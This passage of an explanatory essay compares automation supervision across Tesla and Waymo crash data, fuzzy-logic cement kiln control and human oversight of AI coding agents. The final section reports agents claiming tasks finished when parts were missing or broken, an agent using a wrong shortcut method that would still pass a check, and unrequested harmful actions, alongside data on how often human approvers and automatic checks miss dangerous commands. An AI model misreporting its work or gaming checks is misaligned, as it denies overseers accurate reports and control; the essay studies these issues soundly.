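A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why counting crashes with the system "engaged" can mislead. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street where traffic has to turn right, hit a house and killed a woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the driver told police he had been using the automated driving feature.

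NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had already given a similar account, adding that the pedal was still down after the crash (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

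Investigators do not yet know why the driver pressed it. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches about FSD being too timid. He faces a manslaughter charge, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla. The Next Web writes that the finding clears FSD in this crash, but the NTSB has not gone that far and is still determining the probable cause.

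If the driver caused a crash on a journey that FSD would have completed safely, the crash counts towards n. But people also press the wrong pedal, speed and lose consciousness in cars without automation, so this may be an ordinary human error that FSD did not prevent. Either way, the crash didn't happen because the driver missed a mistake by the system. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade. Without their findings, nobody can tell how many of these crashes resemble Katy and how many resemble the Uber crash.

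### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla says that drivers using FSD have only one major crash in several million miles, which it compares with a much higher rate for US drivers in general. The most important objection is that people use driver assistance more on some roads than on others. In an invented example, a driver has one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, with or without assistance. If 90 percent of the assisted miles are on freeways but only 30 percent of the others are, the rates are

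assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

unassisted: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

The assistance appears to prevent 58 percent of crashes, although it prevents none.

Teslas are also newer than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of all human-driven cars and of recent models. The percentages imply that the recent models had about 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and about 20 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Car age is therefore worth correcting for, but an effect of roughly this size could not explain a severalfold difference.

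Tesla's crash rates are also hard to compare with police statistics, which include many milder crashes, because its published method has relied on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint. Drivers can switch the system off when a road looks difficult, and crashes on those stretches then count as manual driving. Even a fair figure would measure the car and its driver together, not how well the car drives alone.

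In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help, but NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage by type of road.

### Waymo's record without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

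| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, about 3, 80 and 183. They allow for chance in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark.)

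The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo leaves a case out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time. Three more cases would lower the reduction from 95 to about 90 percent. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused, and a car that drives well can still be hit from behind.

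*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, and compares the mix of crash types from 2021 to 2024 with the mix among human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them, while the ratio for human drivers was 1. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes. Misjudged gaps and excessive speed are common human errors in such crashes, so driverless cars don't seem to have inherited these errors at anything like the human rate. The mix alone can't show this, since a crash type's share can fall while the number of those crashes rises, but Waymo's crash rates also suggest it.

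### How fair the human benchmark is

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They used police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

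People don't report every crash, so the human benchmark for injury crashes includes an adjustment for the assumed 32 percent that go unreported. This multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles that were in crashes, so the benchmark has to count vehicles too. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

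Some objections to the benchmark are harder to answer. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic, not with a sober, attentive person in a new car. The insurance study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with recent human-driven models. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars.

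Robotaxis also often travel empty, with no occupants to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This means that empty cars can't explain most of the difference in crash rates.

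The strongest independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below the human rate. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. For injury crashes, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

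IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so the good record applies only to Waymo. The Next Web reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed at about four times the average human rate. But robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that people seldom report, so such raw comparisons can greatly exaggerate the risk.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact points.

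Finally, more travel could offset some of the benefit. If each Waymo mile carries 18 percent of the risk of a human-driven mile, injury crashes would increase only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human-driven one. But if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, any Waymo mile adds some risk. Waymo's argument that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent before its service increased crashes doesn't follow from its figures.

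### Stopped cars and remote staff

Driverless cars can create new problems by stopping. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars. Some of these cars may have braked sensibly to avoid a collision, and others may have stopped where nobody expected it, but the data don't separate the two. Waymo's crash rates include cases where another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not the harm done when a stalled Waymo delays an ambulance. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a cyclist falls while swerving around it.

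A driverless car may still depend on people elsewhere. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing situations. Unlike a Level 2 driver, these workers don't have to keep watching for errors the car hasn't detected, but they can still give a wrong answer. In January 2024, press reports described a remote worker who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to go through a red light in San Francisco. A moped rider entering the intersection lost control and fell.

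Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what they should do. The delays left some of them blocking streets. Because cars in a fleet run the same software, they can all stop or slow down at dark traffic lights and hold up junctions across a city, whereas one hesitant human driver holds up a single junction.

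Waymo's crash rate includes collisions that result from remote workers' mistakes, so the low rate suggests that these mistakes have not cancelled out the benefit so far. But remote staff can't help with an error that the car doesn't recognise, as when Waymo's cars drove through freeway construction zones.

### What differs besides the driver

The records suggest that a car with no one inside watching the road can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. In the cars that IIHS and HLDI studied, adding driver assistance to crash avoidance had no clear further benefit. Both findings fit the view that supervision is a weak point, but they don't show that removing the driver makes a car safer.

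Companies generally remove the driver only once they believe the system seldom makes a serious error. A low q can therefore explain both the empty seat and the good record. In the net-error formula, a car without a supervisor has a total of q, so removing the supervisor reduces error only if

q(1 − m) < (1 − q)n

The left side is the share of tasks in which the supervisor catches an error, and the right side is the share that supervision spoils. For a system that still runs red lights, the left side may be large, and removing the driver could be disastrous even if that driver misses many errors.

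The comparisons also use different baselines. The studies of driver assistance compared cars with others of the same model, many of which already had automatic braking, while Waymo's main benchmark is all local drivers and cars. Owners use driver assistance mostly on freeways, but Waymo's figures cover surface streets. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and Waymo's cars carry a more elaborate set of sensors. Robotaxi companies also maintain their cars and decide where they may drive.

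The comparison also does not isolate the effect of imitation, because Waymo's cars do not rely on learned behaviour alone. Their engineered speed limits may prevent more single-vehicle crashes than anything they learned from people.

A better test would compare the same system with and without a supervisor on similar roads. The IIHS sample includes 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes with a person supervising, but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Tesla's robotaxis may soon allow such a comparison. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that on 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin with a small number of cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla also plans to let owners add their own cars to its robotaxi fleet. If it published crashes and mileage by road type for driving with and without a supervisor, researchers could begin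 to separate the effect of the driver from the effect of the car.

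## Process control built from operators' own rules

Cement kilns are better than Waymo's cars for studying the effect of copying people, because engineers based many kiln controllers on the rules human operators followed. The same kiln can also run under manual control, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the controller.

A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Powdered limestone, clay and sand enter at the upper end and take three or four hours to reach the lower end. A burner there heats them into clinker, the hard lumps that a mill later grinds into cement. A fan draws the hot gases up through the kiln.

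### What a kiln operator does

The operator's main task is to keep the burning zone, near the flame, at the right temperature. Dust makes that temperature very hard to measure, so operators infer it from other signs. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper by an engineer at the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, describes the main ones. Operators look into the kiln, or at a television picture of it, to see whether the clinker turns over steadily or slides in a jerky mass. They watch the torque, the load on the motor that turns the kiln, which rises as the burning zone gets hotter. They also follow tests of the clinker's free lime, the lime that has not combined with the other ingredients. High free lime means the clinker is underburnt.

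These signs can mislead. Falling torque usually means the burning zone is cooling, but a fast fall can also mean the zone has become so hot that the material is melting. When part of the coating inside the kiln breaks off, operators have to ignore the torque until a new coating has settled.

The operator judges the kiln's current state and recent trend, then adjusts the fuel and the draught, changes the kiln's speed and feed together, or does nothing. Engineers first tried to automate this work with mathematical models of the kiln, but the results were disappointing. In the mid-1970s they began to copy the operator instead.

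### From a textbook to a controller

One of their starting points was a 1972 textbook for kiln operators by Peray and Waddell. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, reproduces five of its cases:

| Case | Burning zone temperature | Oxygen in the exhaust gas | Temperature at the upper end | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | OK | low | low | speed up the fan, add fuel |
| 11 | OK | low | OK | reduce fuel slightly |
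| 12 | OK | low | high | reduce fuel, slow the fan |
| 13 | OK | OK | low | speed up the fan, add fuel |
| 14 | OK | OK | OK | none |

An operator can follow these rules without knowing exactly where "low" begins, but a conventional program needs a number. With a sharp cut-off, a tiny change in the oxygen reading could switch the controller from no action to a full correction. Fuzzy logic avoids this by letting a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

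Ostergaard and Gadeberg (1990), in *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, an F.L. Smidth patent, work through a simplified example close to case 11. The normal oxygen level is 1.6 percent. When the sensor reads 1.21 percent, "oxygen is low" is true to degree 0.42, "oxygen is OK" to degree 0.99 and "oxygen is high" to degree 0. The controller has three rules: if oxygen is low, it makes a medium cut in coal; if oxygen is OK, it changes nothing; if oxygen is high, it makes a medium increase. It weights each action by how true its condition is, then finds the balance between them. This gives a cut of 0.105 tonnes of coal an hour, about a fifth of the largest change the controller can make in one step.

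Rules with two conditions work in a similar way. In UNIDO's example, free lime is 1.1 percent, which is "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07. The torque is falling slightly, which counts as "constant" to degree 0.75 and "dropping" to degree 0.08. A rule applies only to the degree of its less true condition. Of the nine rules, three contribute something:

| Free lime | Torque | Rule applies to degree | Full change in fuel (litres an hour) | Contribution |
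|---|---|---|---|---|
| high (0.85) | constant (0.75) | 0.75 | +150 | +113 |
| high (0.85) | dropping (0.08) | 0.08 | +300 | +24 |
| OK (0.07) | dropping (0.08) | 0.07 | +150 | +11 |

The controller adds the contributions and increases the fuel by 148 litres an hour.

In Peray and Waddell's case 14, everything is normal. They tell the operator to take no action, but to "not get overconfident, and keep all conditions under close observation". Controllers copy only the instruction to take no action. The patent has a rule that changes nothing when oxygen is OK, and *A Fuzzy Logic Control application to the Cement Industry* (Sellitto, Balugani and colleagues, 2018) has an almost identical rule for a coal mill. An if-then rule for adjusting fuel can't express the warning, because the warning doesn't call for an adjustment.

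UNIDO's version of the controller reads its two measurements every ten seconds, more consistently than any operator could. But it can't respond to odd-looking clinker or a suspect reading unless engineers have written a rule for that. Suppose the burning zone overheats, the material starts to melt and the torque drops, while the latest free-lime test is still normal. Under UNIDO's nine rules, the controller would then add fuel to a kiln that is already too hot. Working controllers used more measurements than this teaching example, but they too could respond only to what their designers had thought to include.

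Engineers also added things that no operator had told them. Different goals often conflict, so F.L. Smidth's later design ranked them. Each goal has a deviation, e, between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the kiln fully meets the goal. The controller multiplies the actions for every lower-ranked goal by

w = 1 − |e|

For example, if stability ranks above saving fuel and deviates by 0.8, the fuel-saving actions get a fifth of their normal weight. The formula makes this trade-off the same way every time, while an operator may make it by feel.

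A textbook also describes what operators should do, which may differ from what they do. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance* (1990) tested five advisory programs, built from observation of a kiln and from Peray and Waddell's rules, on data logged from that kiln. It measured how closely each program's advice matched the operators' actions, and the comparison also revealed the methods the operators used in practice. A program could score well by repeating the operators' mistakes, so judging it properly requires letting it run the kiln, as with any clone.

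### Results against manual control

The earliest results were modest. Sellitto and colleagues report that the first fuzzy kiln controller, on a Danish kiln in 1978, did slightly better than human operators. UNIDO's 1980 paper concluded that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, and recommended it for dull routine work. This admission is fairly credible because the engineer who wrote it worked for the company developing the system.

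Later trials found larger gains. *Automatic Kiln Control at Oregon Portland Cement Company's Durkee Plant* (Sheridan and Skjøth, 1984) describes a controller installed in 1982. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, records a trial at the Larko plant in Greece, which uses a kiln to prepare nickel ore. The most detailed comparison comes from a Finnish pulp mill that makes lime in a similar kiln. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* (Järvensivu, Saari and Jämsä-Jounela, 2001) compares five months of automatic control there with 15 months of manual control.

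| Kiln | Length of trial | Fuel or heat saved | Other reported gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durkee, Oregon | 6 months | 3–4% | up to 50% less use of lining bricks |
| Larko, Greece | 3 months | about 3.5% | up to 9% more output per hour |
| Pulp mill, Finland | 5 months | nearly 7% | about half as many readings of high sulphur emissions |

Part of the gain probably came from removing random error, much like the clean-up effect in cloned autopilots. According to Sheridan and Skjøth, the Durkee controller made decisions more consistent and less dependent on each operator's own approach to running a kiln. Sellitto and colleagues found that a coal mill produced 3 percent more and used 5 percent less energy with a fuzzy controller than with expert operators. They suggest that operators either miss small drifts or overreact to natural variation. In their worked example, the controller lowers a coal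 feed of 4.5 tonnes an hour by 0.022 tonnes, a change whose benefit an operator would barely notice.

Imitating the operators can't explain all of the improvement in the Finnish results. The middle half of the temperature readings at the burner end spanned 38°C under manual control and 20°C under automatic control. But the average temperature also fell by nearly 40°C and the kiln used less excess air, and both changes save heat even if the kiln is no steadier. The system was also only partly a copy of the operators, because it chose its targets by optimisation and used models fitted to plant data as well as fuzzy rules.

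Temperatures at the other end of the kiln, however, varied more than before, as did the amount of unconverted carbonate left in the lime. On average, slightly more carbonate remained, although another measure of the lime's quality improved.

All these trials compared a kiln before and after a change, without random assignment. Installing a controller also brings new instruments, careful tuning and extra attention from engineers, any of which could improve results. The Larko team spent the first three weeks of its three-month trial modifying the system. The trial missed its target of a 5 percent cut in fuel, though output rose by more than the planned 5 percent. Pouliezos, Papadimitriou and Tselentis (2000), in *Fuzzy vs. manual control in a FeNi plant*, call the Larko results preliminary but estimate that the system would pay for itself in about 1.2 years. Plant owners evidently saw value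 in this kind of control, since a rival rule-based system, LINKman, was running in 42 plants by 1992, according to Haspel (1992), in *ABB-LINKMAN Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*.

The trials measured routine performance, and none counted accidents. Their closest measures of harmful errors were wear on the kiln's lining and peaks in emissions. Better routine control does not necessarily make a plant safer, because its owners can use the improvement for something else. Jantzen explains that an unsteady process needs a safety margin, and that a steadier one can run at higher output, closer to the limits for safe operation and emissions. If a company used the whole margin to raise output, its plant would be no safer than before.

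### What operators kept

The controllers usually ran 85 to 90 percent of the time. People handled the rest, which included some of the riskiest work. After a stop, operators brought the kiln up by hand until it reached 70 to 100 percent of normal load, then switched the controller on. Ostergaard and Gadeberg warn that start-up carries a considerable risk of damage to the kiln and demands a lot of attention.

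Start-ups can account for a much larger share of the harm than of the time, although some people had argued that they were hardly worth automating because they are so short. Suppose half of all damage to a kiln happens in routine running and half in start-ups and upsets. A controller that halves the routine damage then lowers the total by a quarter. If operators get out of practice and do 50 percent more damage in start-ups and upsets, the total returns to its original level. Bainbridge predicted this kind of skill loss, but the kiln trials did not test for it.

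The patented controller automates more of the start-up. It takes over when raw material begins to enter the kiln, at about a third of the normal load. It then lowers the heat used per kilogram of clinker linearly to the normal level, correcting for torque, gases and temperatures. Adding start-up control took about 50 percent more lines of program than controlling normal operation alone. Operators still had to preheat the kiln, for up to 30 hours after a long stop. About a decade later, operators at the Finnish mill still took over for start-ups, shutdowns and major upsets, such as a change in the fuel mixture. Järvensivu and colleagues removed data from abnormal situations before making their comparison, so their figures provide little evidence of how well people managed those periods.

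Operators usually also decided when to use the controller. Jantzen notes that this choice can create conflicts. It can also make the controller look better than it is if operators switch to manual whenever the kiln becomes difficult to control. Tesla's crash figures can be misleading in the same way.

Automating routine control changes how operators spend their attention. A manager at a Turkish cement company, quoted in Fuller Technologies' *Advanced process control contributes to significant energy savings at Turkish cement plant*, says that operators no longer need to worry about optimising the mills and "can concentrate on other tasks". That is a benefit, but people in the gauge-monitoring experiments missed the most failures when their attention was on other tasks.

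Schmidt and Geibel report in *High-level control in cement production* that a rule-based controller runs the mill at one French grinding plant from Friday afternoon to Monday morning with no staff on site. The plant's operations manager says that the controller reacts faster than an operator to protect the equipment, but that the plant would be hard to run for long without it. Schmidt and Geibel work for the company that sells the controller, and they give no failure rate. Their example also doesn't show that a kiln could run unattended, because a kiln is a different machine from a mill.

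### Alarm floods

When automation reaches its limits, it often sounds an alarm so that an operator can step in. One serious fault can disturb dozens of measurements, each with its own alarm, and set off more alarms than the operators can take in, which is called an alarm flood. The best-known cases come from plants whose controls did not imitate operators, so they are evidence about supervising automation, not about automation that copies people.

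At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators did not realise this in time and cut back the pumps that were replacing the water. If they had closed a backup valve or left the pumps running, the accident would have remained minor. In the net-error formula, missing the stuck valve counts towards m, and cutting back the pumps counts towards n.

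The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, or about one every three seconds if that means five minutes. The operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were out of sight. The commission thought that the control room might be adequate for normal operation but was seriously deficient in an accident. It added that the plant's designers had never systematically evaluated how well the room would serve in one.

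The commission called the operators' inappropriate action the major factor that made the accident serious, in a passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics. But it also blamed poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at another utility had analysed the misleading combination of readings that could occur, but nobody had passed the warning on to the plants.

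A similar problem arose at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which had an explosion and fires on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

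Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends having no more alarms than one operator can effectively monitor and documenting the response each one requires. A controller can also check whether its measurements agree. In a design Jantzen describes for a distillation column, the program closes a valve and then checks that the flow through it has stopped. If liquid is still flowing, the program warns the operator that the valve may have failed. The operator then has a possible diagnosis, instead of having to work one out from a flood of separate alarms.

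### Controllers that learn

Some newer controllers learn from plant data instead of following written rules. Many learn how the kiln responds to changes in fuel or air and use that to calculate what to do, rather than imitating an operator. Schmidt and Geibel describe a system from 2001 that used a camera to analyse the flame, predicted the free lime and ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without anyone intervening.

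Schmidt and Geibel also report that many companies later went back to fuzzy rules. A kiln's lining wears, its fuel and raw materials vary, and sensors drift, so a model trained on last year's kiln may not fit this year's. Engineers can retrain the model, but Schmidt and Geibel consider regular retraining impractical in many plants. Their company sells rule-based systems. AI has also improved greatly since they wrote in 2020, so their judgment may no longer hold. Written rules need upkeep too. Schmidt and Geibel mention that two large cement groups' own rule-based systems depended on regular visits by experts.

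Siemens likewise says kilns are hard to control partly because measurements are poor and the kiln's behaviour changes over time. It says automatic control usually covers only the secondary variables, leaving the operator responsible for the most important ones.

An outdated learned controller can be hard to supervise because it may keep producing plausible settings without raising an alarm. Schmidt and Geibel's solution is a rule-based system that takes over when the learned model's results become unrealistic. This spares the operator some checking, but engineers still have to decide in advance which results count as unrealistic.

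## How well people supervise AI agents

A learned kiln controller can keep producing plausible settings after it has gone out of date, and nothing alerts the operator. People who supervise AI agents often face the same difficulty. A coding agent plans how to meet a request, then reads files, runs commands and edits code until it reports that it has finished. Its mistakes may be in code that runs without errors and looks tidy. Most of the evidence so far comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents heavily.

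### What a supervisor does

Before an agent starts, the person supervising it can steer it, for example by revising its plan or limiting which folders it may open. While it works, the person can approve or refuse single actions, such as a command that deletes files, or watch its progress and interrupt. Afterwards, the person can check the finished work.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, argues that intervening helps only if the person knows enough about the agent, and sees enough of its work, to tell when it is needed. Showing the person all of the work can be as useless as showing none of it. The report describes a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230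 words, to answer. A person could check the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map, but checking how the agents reached it would mean reading messages that together are as long as a research paper.

### How human an agent's mistakes are

AI agents only partly imitate people. They may repeat errors from the human text they first learned to imitate. But they are also trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as code that passes its tests, and they can learn shortcuts from it that no person demonstrated.

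An agent's mistakes may be harder to recognise than a person's. Reviewers have learned from the mistakes of colleagues, whose clumsy passages often show where they were unsure. An agent's code may be as fluent where it is wrong as where it is right. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51 percent found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41 percent said agents often reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. But large changes are hard to review whoever wrote them, so the survey doesn't show that unfamiliar kinds of error caused the difficulty.

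### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe.

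Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions.

| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands caught | Miss rate (m) |
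|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 86.4% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 11.0% |
| Either of them | 943 of 1,053 | 10.4% |

The testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They also added little to the automatic check, catching only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because people get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Blocking a safe command is also an error, but the published results don't include how many the automatic check blocked. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past it.

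Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

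Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, and the difference was not significant. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews.

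Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they approved actions without close review (70 percent, against 43 percent of those who had not). The difference remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These findings are based on people's own accounts of their habits, and the sample does not represent all developers.

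### Watching and interrupting

Many people stop approving each action as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

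Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched from approving every step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate might rise when they stop doing so, even if they watch no more closely. Counts of interruptions, like counts of self-driving car disengagements, also leave out the problems that people missed.

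*SWE-chat*, an independent study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. In 45.7 percent, they waited for the agent to stop and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Most of the supervision in these logs therefore took place after the agent had acted.

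Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted. The users and periods differed, so both results could be right. But a supervisor can't count on an agent to signal that it is unsure.

An agent is easy to watch when its turns are short, and the median turn in the public logs lasted about 20 seconds. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Few people are likely to follow an agent closely for that long, because attention fades quickly when little happens.

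### Checking finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two, it passed all the checks that came with the task but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

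The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, a miss rate of about 61 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. The trouble was what they chose to do:

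| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero, but to think of that test a person has to imagine how the code might be wrong.

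Participants improved with practice and feedback. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51 percent in the last three. They did not check more often in the second half, but they targeted their checks better, and their confidence hardly changed.

Participants may also have quickly begun checking less carefully after a success. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. It fits the older finding that people relax when a machine performs steadily.

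The experiment had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it measured m but not p, the error rate of a person working alone. It therefore can't show whether the agent increased the total number of errors.

The public logs come closer to that comparison. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the code for security weaknesses before and after each change. The program found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99 percent of the new code, 0.15 when a person and an agent had both contributed, and 0.12 when a person had written everything. After whatever supervision took place, code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times as many apparent weaknesses per line as human code.

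This is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm. Many weaknesses that such programs report are never exploited, and developers may let the agent write experiments and prototypes while they write the important code themselves. The people who wrote all their own code could also use an agent to explain things or find bugs, so they weren't quite working alone.

### A right answer by a wrong method

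Passi and Singh spent time with a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The normal method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the problem only when they went through the agent's procedure.

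In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher quickly checked the analysis by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But the plot could still look right if every label were off by one video frame, which could happen if the agent moved data between a programming language that numbers from zero and another that numbers from one.

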